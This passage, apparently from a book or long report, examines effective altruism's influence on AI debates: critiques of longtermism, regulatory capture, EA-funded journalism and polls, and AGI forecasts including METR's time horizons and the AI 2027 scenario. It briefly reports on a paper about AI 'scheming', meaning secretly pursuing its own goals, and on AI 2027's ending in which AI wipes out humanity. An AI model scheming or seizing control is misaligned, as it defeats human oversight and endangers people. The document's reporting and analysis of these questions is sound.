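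Torres's most serious charge is that a promise of paradise could justify almost any sacrifice. If losing trillions of future lives is far worse than eight billion deaths, someone might neglect or even harm people today to protect the future. Torres cites Yudkowsky's view that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent an AI catastrophe. Brennan answers that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, which someone would have to enforce. Brennan adds that most longtermists treat arguments for sacrificing people for a tiny reduction in risk as paradoxes to solve, not as instructions. This fairly describes their conduct, but it doesn't settle how much sacrifice they should accept, and Brennan admits that they have trouble finding a principled answer.

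Gebru and Torres have a better argument against AGI that doesn't depend on eugenics. They hold that nobody can properly test a system intended for every task, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper. Engineers can test a translation program by checking its translations, but they can't list every test a system should pass if it is also meant for medical advice, programming and whatever else a customer thinks of. Gebru and Torres therefore want companies to build systems with a defined purpose.

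### Rules and publicity

Critics also complain that extinction warnings benefit the companies that build AI, partly as publicity. A chief executive who says his product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may interest investors and customers. Jaiswal reports Gebru and Torres's view that companies can present themselves as guardians of humanity's future while releasing unsafe products and avoiding responsibility for the results.

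Loi and colleagues add that the danger of extinction costs a company nothing in the near future. The company keeps its profits unless people lose control of AI, at which point profits no longer matter. Compensating an artist whose work it copied or an applicant its software rejected would cost it money now. This explains why an executive might prefer to talk about extinction. It does not show that the executive is insincere, and it no longer applies once a government responds to the warning with a rule that costs the company money.

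Such a rule could still help large companies against small ones. Suppose every AI developer had to pay $5 million a year for safety audits. A company with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on audits, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Altman gave critics a reason to suspect that motive in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models.

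Personal ties strengthened the suspicion. According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), Jason Matheny, whose RAND staff had proposed licensing and helped draft Biden's executive order, was also briefly a trustee of a trust connected with Anthropic. He stepped down within months of the trust's announcement in 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. His resignation suggests that he took the problem seriously, though he could have avoided it by declining the post.

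The theory fits less well with the rules that governments considered. The main reporting requirement in Biden's order applied only to training runs that would cost about $100 million or more. Few start-ups could spend that much, so the burden fell on the largest companies. A licensing system with a low threshold would have burdened smaller companies too, but Congress never passed one.

Large companies also fought some of the proposals backed by people who worried about extinction. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although the political arm of the Center for AI Safety had sponsored it and Altman and Hassabis had signed the centre's statement the year before. The companies would have had little reason to oppose the bill if it had benefited them, so their opposition is evidence against the claim that safety groups were working for the industry. But a company may welcome a mild federal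 licence and still oppose a state law that exposes it to lawsuits, so the opposition is not evidence against the claim that executives found the warnings useful as long as nobody acted on them.

### Whether the warnings sped AI up

The warnings may have benefited the industry most by helping to create some of its leading companies. Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, made this argument in Palladium magazine in January 2025, writing that people who called AI supremely powerful and dangerous persuaded ambitious listeners that it was worth building. His essay is a polemic, and he sometimes exaggerates, as when he writes that the household of Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei "controls" Anthropic. But much of his history is consistent with other evidence.

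He starts with DeepMind, whose founder met Peter Thiel at an event held by Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Thiel, a donor to the institute, became DeepMind's first investor, and Jaan Tallinn also invested early. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed the 2015 open letter on AI safety and co-founded OpenAI later that year. Open Philanthropy then backed OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, raised most of their early money from donors close to effective altruism.

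The movement also supplied AI companies with staff. According to Landau-Taylor, the organisers of EA Global invited the companies' leaders to speak and recruit there from 2015, and leading figures in the movement did not openly criticise the companies until 2022. A young researcher who believed that AI was the most important problem could reasonably conclude that an AI company was the place to work on it.

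Landau-Taylor says it was foreseeable that publicity about AGI might inspire people to build it faster. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, about this risk. He recalls that both thought it entirely plausible and that neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but Karnofsky and Dewey published similar worries about a race before Open Philanthropy's partnership with OpenAI.

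People worried about AI helped to found or fund three leading companies. It is harder to say how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result, because others were already working on it. Researchers at universities and large companies produced many of the advances in deep learning, and in 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy supplied only a small part of OpenAI's money. The case that worried funders made a difference is strongest for Anthropic, which relied on them before it had a product to sell. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, Google would have had fewer rivals and less reason to hurry, but it would still have had its researchers and computers.

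The usual defence of starting AI companies is that cautious people should be among the leaders. This defence holds only if a company's safety work outweighs the pressure it puts on competitors to move faster. Landau-Taylor writes that some leading figures have since said they regret helping to start the companies.

He expects the same mistake with governments. If campaigners convince Washington that AI will decide humanity's future, he thinks officials will fund military research instead of stopping development, as he says they have with other powerful technologies over the past century. Officials' interest in staying ahead of China makes this plausible. But Biden's order did not put the government in charge of building AI, and Trump revoked it eleven days before the essay appeared, so little federal regulation remained by which to judge the prediction.

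Landau-Taylor also doubts that slowing AI down would help. He argues that American institutions have been getting worse at handling complicated problems, so a delay of five or ten years might leave a less competent government in charge when AGI arrives. He also believes that nobody can predict when that will be, and that campaigners therefore can't know whether a delay would help or hurt. He would rather they worked on improving institutions in general.

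But a delay could be useful even if governments did not improve, because researchers could spend the time learning how to control AI systems. Landau-Taylor would be right to ask whether their work has advanced as fast as the technology, and how many of them now work for the companies he blames for speeding up AI development.

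## Journalism, podcasts and polls

Few voters read LessWrong or Open Philanthropy's reports. The ideas in them reached the wider public mainly through journalists. Since 2018, people close to effective altruism have written some of that journalism and funded more of it.

### Future Perfect

In October 2018 the American news site Vox launched Future Perfect, a section that covers the news from an effective altruist point of view. In a talk about the section's first year, also titled *Future Perfect*, Kelsey Piper recalled hearing rumours of it at EA Global in San Francisco, where the Vox writer Dylan Matthews was telling people about a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. The foundation, which is not part of the movement, gave $380,000 over 14 months, Nieman Lab (2018) reported. Later donors included the BEMC Foundation and Animal Charity Evaluators, according to the EA Forum's *Future Perfect*.

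Future Perfect's first stories were about Bill Gates, extreme poverty and epidemics. Two months later Piper published a long explanation of why AI might threaten humanity, which brought Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments to people who read Vox for ordinary news. In her launch-day post on the EA Forum, *Vox has a new department, Future Perfect, covering the world*, she had hoped that attention would bring the movement energy and influence, but worried that its ideas might get watered down as they spread.

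Future Perfect also received a grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation, awarded in August 2022 for a reporting project. After FTX collapsed that November, Piper published an exchange of messages in which Bankman-Fried described much of his talk about ethics as a game people play to be liked. Vox disclosed the grant in the article and put the project on hold.

Some of the section's best-known work on AI does not depend on any view about AGI. In May 2024 Piper revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, and the company dropped the terms. Her colleagues have questioned the movement's fears. Transformer cites a Vox article by Sigal Samuel about a paper on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. The paper warned that worried researchers might read too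 much into a model's behaviour, as researchers who taught sign language to apes had done 50 years earlier.

### How the Tarbell fellowship works

Vox employs its own writers, while the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which opened in 2022, pays people to report for other organisations.

According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, applicants take a work test and an interview with the centre before they meet any editors. Those selected take a three-month remote course on AI and journalism, attend a week-long summit, and then work full-time in a newsroom for nine months. The salary for 2027–28 is $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Host newsrooms have included Time, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) also lists Bloomberg, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024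 to 16 in 2025.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million given to the centre since 2022, 89% of it by Coefficient Giving and 8% by Jaan Tallinn.

The centre's director, Cillian Crosson, describes two firewalls, one between the donors and the centre and another between the centre and the newsrooms (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Editors at the host newsroom supervise the fellows, and neither the centre nor its donors choose their stories. The centre publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

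These rules protect the articles from interference, but the centre and its donors can still influence who writes them. The centre says it selects fellows for their journalism and knowledge of AI, not their ideology. But it interviews applicants before the newsrooms do, and it advertises on the EA Forum, for example in *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*. As with the Horizon fellowship, this is likely to attract people who already share the donors' concerns.

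The donors and the centre also have a view about AGI. Open Philanthropy classed a $575,000 grant for the fellowship under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". In an appeal to donors on Manifund, the centre listed journalists' scepticism about transformative AI arriving within 20 years among the problems with AI coverage. The centre plainly hopes that more journalists will take that possibility seriously, but it need not be asking fellows to agree, since a reporter can examine the possibility carefully and still conclude that it is unlikely.

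### The complaints of OpenAI and the Washington Examiner

In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofit organisations that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the Tarbell Center had paid the reporter and had taken money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations in the story. The complaint did not dispute the article's facts. NBC then added a disclosure to the article. OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about the complaint.

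NBC should have told readers about the connection from the start. But the institute's $150,000 was less than 1% of the money in Manifund's database. The main donors have a more important conflict of interest, since Moskovitz and Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Moskovitz has promised to give away any profit, and Tani notes that fellows have criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Still, readers of a fellow's story about OpenAI would probably want to know that the reporter's salary came mostly from early investors in a competitor.

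The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made a broader accusation that November. Its reporter reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. He argued that the stories amplified the donors' concerns, and that the money gave those concerns an advantage when newsrooms were short of staff. NBC had taken on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs.

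The argument about staffing is stronger than the evidence about content. A donor who pays for a reporter on one subject increases coverage of that subject, even if the reporter is completely independent. Many of the stories the Examiner listed, however, were about deepfakes, bigotry in AI models, cheating or the energy that data centres use, which concern critics such as Timnit Gebru at least as much as they concern effective altruists. The review also did not compare these stories with articles by other reporters at the same outlets, who may have been just as negative.

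Crosson told Tani it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. Naina Bajekal, a former executive editor of Time who now speaks for Coefficient Giving, said the funder had no involvement in coverage decisions. Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, but advised editors to think carefully before accepting reporters paid by a group with a point of view. Semafor, where he works, had briefly taken a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. He asked a media ethics expert for an opinion, but the expert had ties to one of the organisations involved and declined to comment.

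Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended a $10,000 grant to the centre after several of its fellows had interviewed him. He wrote on Manifund that they had read the research, made fewer mistakes than other journalists and asked critical questions. His praise is useful evidence about their preparation, but his recommendation also means that someone they had interviewed helped to fund their employer.

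Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports that OpenAI also funds journalism. In July 2026 the company committed another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits for its technology, to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. The money is not specifically for reporting on AI, so it gives OpenAI less direct influence over coverage of its own industry.

The Tarbell Center is moving from funding individual reporters to funding whole teams. In October 2026 it announced a fund of at least $10 million to spend by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reports that the first grants were $250,000 for an NPR team that covers power and influence, and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. The fund's priorities include investigations of AI companies and of lobbying.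 Newton had worked with the centre before, and Roose said it had not interfered. But a newsroom can easily manage without one fellow, while a team that depends on a large grant has a reason to avoid upsetting the people who might renew it.

### Media of the movement's own

80,000 Hours has published a podcast since 2017, with interviews that often last more than two hours. In 2025 it started a video channel, AI in Context, whose retelling of the scenario *AI 2027* drew millions of views. The organisation also keeps a list of jobs for listeners and viewers who find an episode convincing.

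Transformer, a newsletter about AI and politics, is closer to ordinary journalism. The Tarbell Center publishes it, and its editor, Shakeel Hashim, used to run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says its staff see a "non-negligible chance" that transformative AI is close, but do not claim to know how likely it is or when it might arrive. Staff cannot own shares in individual companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company cannot cover that company. They do not disclose friendships. Most newspapers don't either, but in such a close-knit field this leaves many personal ties undisclosed.

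Donors also pay people to explain AI risk online. Open Philanthropy has funded Rational Animations, which makes cartoons about AI and philosophy, and an EA fund has supported Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for years. The Future of Life Institute pays online creators to cover AI. These creators do not have to meet a newsroom's standards of balance, and viewers may not know who paid for the videos.

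### What the AI Policy Institute asked

Polls gave campaigners a way to show politicians that voters were worried. Daniel Colson's Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute began publishing them in August 2023. Matsakis reported that it had initial funding from anonymous donors in technology and finance, and that by October it said it had met two dozen lawmakers. Outlets including Axios and Vox covered its polls.

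The polling company YouGov conducted the first survey, of about 1,000 American voters. Asked whether to slow AI down or speed it up, 72% chose slowing down and 8% speeding up. Seventy per cent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In September, Future Perfect reported another of the institute's polls, in which 63% said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and the rest did not know.

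Survey respondents tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them, especially on subjects they have not thought about. The statement about extinction also leaves out the downsides of reducing the risk. The institute's opponents could also word questions to their advantage. In 2024 the institute's polls found strong support for California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, while a business group told respondents that the bill could mean huge fines for small start-ups and found more opposition than support.

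Pew Research Center and Gallup have asked comparable questions and have no campaign to promote. Gallup conducted its 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technology and security.

| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slow AI down, or speed it up | 72% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Concerned about AI, or excited | 62% to 21% |
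| Pew, 2023 | More concerned than excited, or more excited than concerned | 52% to 10%, with 36% equally both |
| Pew, 2024 | Worried that government will not go far enough in regulating AI, or will go too far | 58% to 21% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it faster with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |

The institute's wording does not seem to explain the public's caution. In its survey, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about three to one. In Pew's, the ratio was about five to one, although Pew also let people say they were equally concerned and excited. Gallup mentioned slower development as a drawback of safety rules, and a large majority still supported them.

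But none of the Pew or Gallup questions in the table is about extinction or superintelligence. Someone who wants stricter rules may be thinking of scams, jobs or privacy. The polls are good evidence that Americans favour regulation, but weaker evidence that they share the movement's reasons for it.

### What changed public opinion

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% in August 2023, and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025. But in Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, and was the same in 2025.

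No study has isolated the effect of EA-funded coverage on these figures. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments did not compare EA-funded articles with others or follow readers over time.

The jump in concern that Pew measured came before the AI Policy Institute's first poll could have had much effect, and before the Tarbell fellowship reached its later size. Pew's figure hardly changed as the fellowship grew from seven fellows to 16. Paid journalism is therefore unlikely to have caused the main rise in concern, though it may have kept concern from falling or given readers more specific things to worry about.

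ChatGPT is the most obvious other cause, because it had just made AI familiar to millions of people. But using a chatbot does not clearly make people more or less worried. According to Pew, the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in mid-2023 to 34% in early 2025, while overall concern about AI stayed about the same. Familiarity may have reassured some people and alarmed others.

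People can worry about AI taking jobs without believing in superintelligence. In Pew's 2024 survey, 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Data centres have given people another reason to object to AI, because they can raise electricity bills and use land and water. Data Center Watch, a research group, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of these disputes came too late to explain the jump in 2023, but they can turn general unease into votes on particular projects.

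The heads of AI companies have also frightened people. In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. A warning from someone who sells the technology may carry more weight with the public than one from a philosopher. But such warnings are hard to separate entirely from the movement's influence, because an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded gathered the company heads' signatures for the 2023 statement on extinction.

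## 2023 to 2026: Forecasts of a few years

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Ajeya Cotra had just moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040. Within four years, several prominent effective altruists thought that AGI would probably arrive by the mid-2030s, and the heads of the largest AI companies expected it sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which Benjamin Todd published in March 2025 and revised in October 2026, records how quickly the executives shortened their forecasts. Demis Hassabis's estimate went from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to three to five years in January 2025. A year later, Dario Amodei said that AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if progress continued at the same rate.

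Todd thinks the executives are too optimistic, but he also gives technical reasons for earlier dates. He estimates that the effective computation used to train models was growing about twelvefold each year, roughly the pace that Cotra did not foresee in 2020.

In 2024 many observers thought that training ever larger models on text was bringing smaller gains. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train a model called o1. Its researchers gave the model problems with answers they could check, had it write out its reasoning, and adjusted it to favour reasoning that ended in the right answer. On a test of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing in 2023, while o1 scored 70%, about as well as specialists in each subject.

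Companies also let models run longer before answering and gave them tools to act as agents. Small gains in an agent's reliability can greatly improve its chance of finishing a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of finishing a 20-step task without a mistake, but at 99% per step its chance is 82%. This helps explain why people mocked coding agents at the end of 2025 but many programmers relied on them a few months later.

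### 80,000 Hours takes a bet

Earlier forecast dates for AGI changed the priorities of the movement's main careers organisation. Bowerman (2025) announced on 20 March, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that the staff would put their proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. They thought it plausible that a company would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms for AI were still unsettled, so people who entered the field soon might help shape them.

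According to 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the staff would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and would do less to build the effective altruism community. Old articles would stay online, and the job board would still list other jobs but hold them to a higher standard. The staff conceded that other causes would become more neglected and that they were "taking a bet" that might fail.

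Like Karnofsky's bet in 2016, this one can be justified even if AGI is unlikely to arrive early. But a careers adviser also risks other people's time. Someone who gives up a career in pandemic prevention in 2025 cannot easily resume it in 2032 if AI progress stalls. 80,000 Hours (2025) did tell its newsletter subscribers in June 2025 that there was a good chance AGI would not arrive by 2030, and that some people thought it was decades away.

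Todd's argument for 2030 depends on trends that cannot last much longer. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes all the leading AI chips, and AI chips already take up about half of its most advanced capacity. Todd thinks world chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, the computation available for training would grow by about half each year instead of tripling. Companies will also run short of researchers to hire. He concludes that by around 2030, either AI will earn enough money and do enough research to sustain its own progress, or progress will slow.

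In October 2026 he gave a 40% chance to AI having transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to this happening later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He added that these numbers could move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. He also dropped one piece of evidence from the 2025 version, a paper claiming that an AI tool had made leading materials scientists 80% more productive, after MIT said it had no confidence in the data.

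### METR's time horizon

Todd and many others rely on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. METR's researchers collect tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, time skilled people doing them, and measure how often an AI model succeeds at tasks of each length. The model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish an hour-long task in minutes.

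GPT-2 had a horizon of a few seconds in 2019, and GPT-4 had a horizon of a few minutes in 2023. By September 2026 the best models had horizons of more than 16 hours and had become too capable for METR's original set of tasks. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years, and Todd estimates that they have doubled about every four months since 2024.

To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to choose what length of task would count as success and assume a doubling time. Todd prefers a stricter version of the measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was about three hours in September 2026. A month of work is about 167 hours, nearly six doublings away. AI would reach month-long tasks in the second half of 2028 if the length doubles every four months, or in early 2030 at the older rate of seven months. A two-year project takes about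 4,000 working hours, which AI would reach in early 2030 at the faster rate or late 2032 at the slower one.

The choice of horizon can matter more than the rate of doubling. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite way to score the result, while most jobs involve vague goals and years of accumulated context. METR has found that models do worse on the messier tasks in its set, but are also improving quickly at them. Nobody knows whether a model that can finish a clearly specified month-long programming task could do a month of an ordinary manager's work.

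METR has clear ties to effective altruism. It began as ARC Evals, the group that worked with Britain's AI taskforce, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Its donors include Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors in the movement, and it has received grants on the recommendation of Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to METR. Cotra now works at METR. But its first large institutional funding came through The Audacious Project, whose backers include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

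METR also depends on the companies it studies, which give it free use of their models. Its founder listed this as a conflicting incentive in an appeal for donations on the EA Forum (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). At the time, it accepted some donations from individual employees of AI companies, but it no longer does.

These ties are a reason to read METR's interpretations with care, but they do not explain the trend. METR has also published results that support sceptics, such as a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. Outsiders can examine the time horizon far more easily than the conversations behind Karnofsky's 2016 forecast.

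### The authors and readers of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, which presented the trend as a story. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in 2024 and called for more openness from AI companies. In 2021 he had written a scenario that anticipated controls on chips and training runs costing $100 million. The other authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an excellent record; Thomas Larsen, who had worked at MIRI; and Romeo Dean, a student at Harvard. Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more readable.

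Many of the people involved came from the movement or the rationalist community. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, built the project's website. The site's *About* page lists Cotra, Carlsmith, Karnofsky, MacAskill and Toner among those who commented on drafts. It also lists Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is near. Bengio publicly recommended the scenario, though he noted that nobody can see the future.

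AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company. In early 2026 OpenBrain's AI speeds up its research on algorithms by 50%. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal a newer model. In March OpenBrain develops a "superhuman coder" and runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Research speeds up only fourfold, because experiments still take time and computing power. But the AIs keep improving themselves, and by the end of the year they surpass humans at everything. The scenario has two endings. In one, the companies and governments keep racing and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, they slow down in time to keep control.

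Kokotajlo and his colleagues took the scenario to officials as well as the public. Before publication, they refined it through a four-hour role-playing exercise in which 8 to 14 people act out what happens after April 2027. They have run the exercise more than 30 times, with players including congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Alexander mentions in *Introducing AI 2027* that Larsen had previously run the Center for AI Policy, which advised politicians of both parties. Within two weeks of publication, Kokotajlo and Lifland discussed the scenario on a podcast for lawyers and policy specialists (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*).

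In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. He was not sure that the United States could pause AI development even if things went wrong, because China might continue. The scenario had reached the White House, but a reader could take its danger seriously and still draw the conclusion that its racing ending was meant to warn against.

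### How the authors got their dates

The date of the superhuman coder comes from *Timelines Forecast*, in which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated it using two methods. They define a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task involved in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for every human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

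One forecasting model extends METR's trend in time horizons. In March 2025 the best public AI had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and Jurkovic and Lifland estimated that this would double every four and a half months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks, or 250 working hours, which is ten doublings away. At a constant rate, ten doublings would take 45 months and end in December 2028. But the two forecasters gave a 40% to 45% chance to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings would then take 29 months and end in August 2027. Lifland thought the AI would need a horizon of ten years, which by the same arithmetic gives 2031 at a constant rate, or 2028 on the faster curve. The forecasting model then adjusts for cost and speed, and for AI's help with AI research.

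The other method starts from a test of AI research tasks that take people about eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, then added time for each remaining gap between the test and real work, such as handling huge programs or coping without clear feedback. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates. These were the median dates for a superhuman coder:

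| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | Not estimated |
| Test and remaining gaps, April 2025 | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All factors considered, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Time horizon, revised May 2025 | 2029 | Not revised | Not estimated |
| Test and remaining gaps, revised May 2025 | 2030 | Not revised | Not revised |

After considering everything, none of the three thought 2027 was the median date, only that it was one of the most likely single years, which is a much weaker claim. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Many readers understandably took the title as the forecast, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to correct them.

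FutureSearch's dates were later largely because its forecasters allowed more time to close the gaps. They allowed 18 months for AI to learn to work without ready-made tests and feedback, while Lifland allowed six and Jurkovic three. They argued in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that an AI able to write about 500 lines of code in a controlled setting might still be very far from replacing a company's engineers. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* called the whole method unreliable, because people who close the known gaps usually discover new ones. The reply conceded that something similar had happened with chess, which people once thought would require general intelligence.

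### Errors in the model

The faster curve drew the most serious technical criticism. If the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one takes 10% less time, then infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. When one reader replaced the initial 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave 2026 as the most likely time for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035. A forecast that changes so little with the ability of today's AI depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

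The authors had some reasons for that shape. Horizons had grown faster since 2024, and a person who can manage a two-month project may need few extra skills for a four-month one. But these reasons do not explain why the reduction should be 10% rather than 3% or 20%, and the April model treated 10% as certain.

The code also contained a mistake in how it modeled AI gradually speeding up AI research on the way to the superhuman coder. If research starts out 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI and ends up 8.5 times as fast, the speed at the halfway point was meant to be 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the mistake in December 2025 and said it had made the median about nine months too early.

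They responded to criticism unusually openly, publishing the code and offering $100 to anyone who found an error, and Lifland revised the model within weeks. In December 2025 the team replaced it with one that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding.

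In 2026 the authors moved their dates earlier again as coding agents improved. Todd reported that by October they expected full automation of coding around 2027 to 2030, and AI better than experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years after that. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but these dates moved by years in both directions within 18 months, so an official should not plan around any one of them.

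### Forecasts from outside the movement

Other forecasters give dates from the late 2020s to the middle of the century, partly because they are predicting different things. 80,000 Hours alone has used two definitions of AGI in one year. Todd defines it as AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, while Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, requires only that it compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks, or on the most valuable ones.

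| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, June 2026 | AGI, which he did not define in the remark | "only a few years" away |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI is better than humans at essentially everything | A few years at most, if the trend continues |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests that includes a long conversation with judges and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
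| Toby Ord, July 2026 | AI could take over the world if it wanted to, and science advances at least twice as fast | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

The 2050 date in the last row assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute's median expert gave that an 80% chance, which implies only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the median date without the condition would be some years later. The institute's superforecasters gave 2047 on the same condition.

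Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Ord's standard is at least as demanding as the institute's, yet his date is 12 years earlier. Metaculus forecasters also answered an easier question about "weakly general" AI, which requires no robotics, and expected such a system in August 2028.

None of these groups is an obvious authority. Company leaders know about unreleased models but profit from excitement about AI. The institute's experts and superforecasters have less to gain, but superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, and the institute has warned that its median expert also seems to be underestimating it. Anyone can join Metaculus, and its forecasters may not be independent of the movement. Metaculus's main AGI forecast moved from 2030 to 2033 during 2025, when many effective altruists were becoming more confident.

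### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known alternative to *AI 2027* in the same month. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the world a great deal, but over decades, and as a tool that people can keep under control.

"AI as Normal Technology," a 2025 paper by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes inventing a method from building useful products with it, and building products from getting people to adopt them. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and banks have even more reason to adopt AI slowly, since their mistakes can do serious harm and they are closely regulated. Test scores can also mislead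 people about how useful a model is. Passing the bar exam shows that a model knows the law, but lawyers spend little of their time answering exam questions.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments will have time to respond to problems as they appear. They recommend making society more resilient, for instance through better cyber defences. They favour this over restricting who may build advanced AI, because they fear restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies.

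The main disagreement with *AI 2027* is about whether AI can improve without the rest of the economy. In the scenario, OpenBrain uses AI to write code and run experiments on its own computers, so the AI can become superhuman even if hospitals, banks and other organisations are slow to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI needs real-world experience to learn most valuable skills, and that it cannot get much of this inside a data centre. The evidence so far supports their argument more strongly for medicine and management than for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

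### Doubters in the movement

Toby Ord, one of effective altruism's founders, similarly told Wiblin (2026) that an AI might become superintelligent in a data centre and still resemble a brilliant new graduate, who would not be ready to run Apple. He thought it might need from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. In 2017 his median date for AGI was 2034, so his forecast of 2038 for transformative AI is an exception to the general shift towards earlier dates, although the two milestones differ. He still could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, and wanted governments to prepare for both early and late arrival.

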